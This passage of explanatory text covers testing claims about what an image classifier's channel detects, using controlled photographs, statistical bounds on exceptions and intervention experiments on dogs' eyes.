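Agreement is most useful for the second claim, but the experiment that would settle that claim takes only a few runs of the model with the eyes replaced. Those runs are better evidence than a second heat map. Agreement is therefore more useful for choosing which of thousands of photographs or channels to test than as a substitute for the test.

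For the third claim, the photographs should separate the eyes from whatever usually appears with them. If every photograph shows a dog's whole face, both maps could highlight the eyes only because the eyes have the sharpest edges. Pictures of eyes without faces, and of faces with the eyes painted over, would show whether the channel depends on the eyes. The prediction should be made before looking at the activations, because almost any pattern can look sensible afterwards.

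The fourth claim is the hardest to establish because it covers every image the analyst hasn't tried. Both maps describe photographs that activated the channel, so neither can reveal a second pattern that those photographs don't contain. Searching for exceptions can only put an upper limit on how common they are. If 300 random photographs without dogs' eyes all leave the channel inactive, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such photographs activate it. A system that processes a million such photographs a day could still encounter nearly 10,000 exceptions. The limit also applies only to the kind of photographs in the sample.

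The fifth claim doesn't follow from the other four, because later layers could ignore the channel without changing any of its maps. Ablation can't confirm the description either, as $h_1$ in network B shows. Someone who says that a network recognises dogs by their eyes, through this channel, therefore needs one experiment that changes the eyes and records the channel's activation, and another that changes the channel and records the class score.
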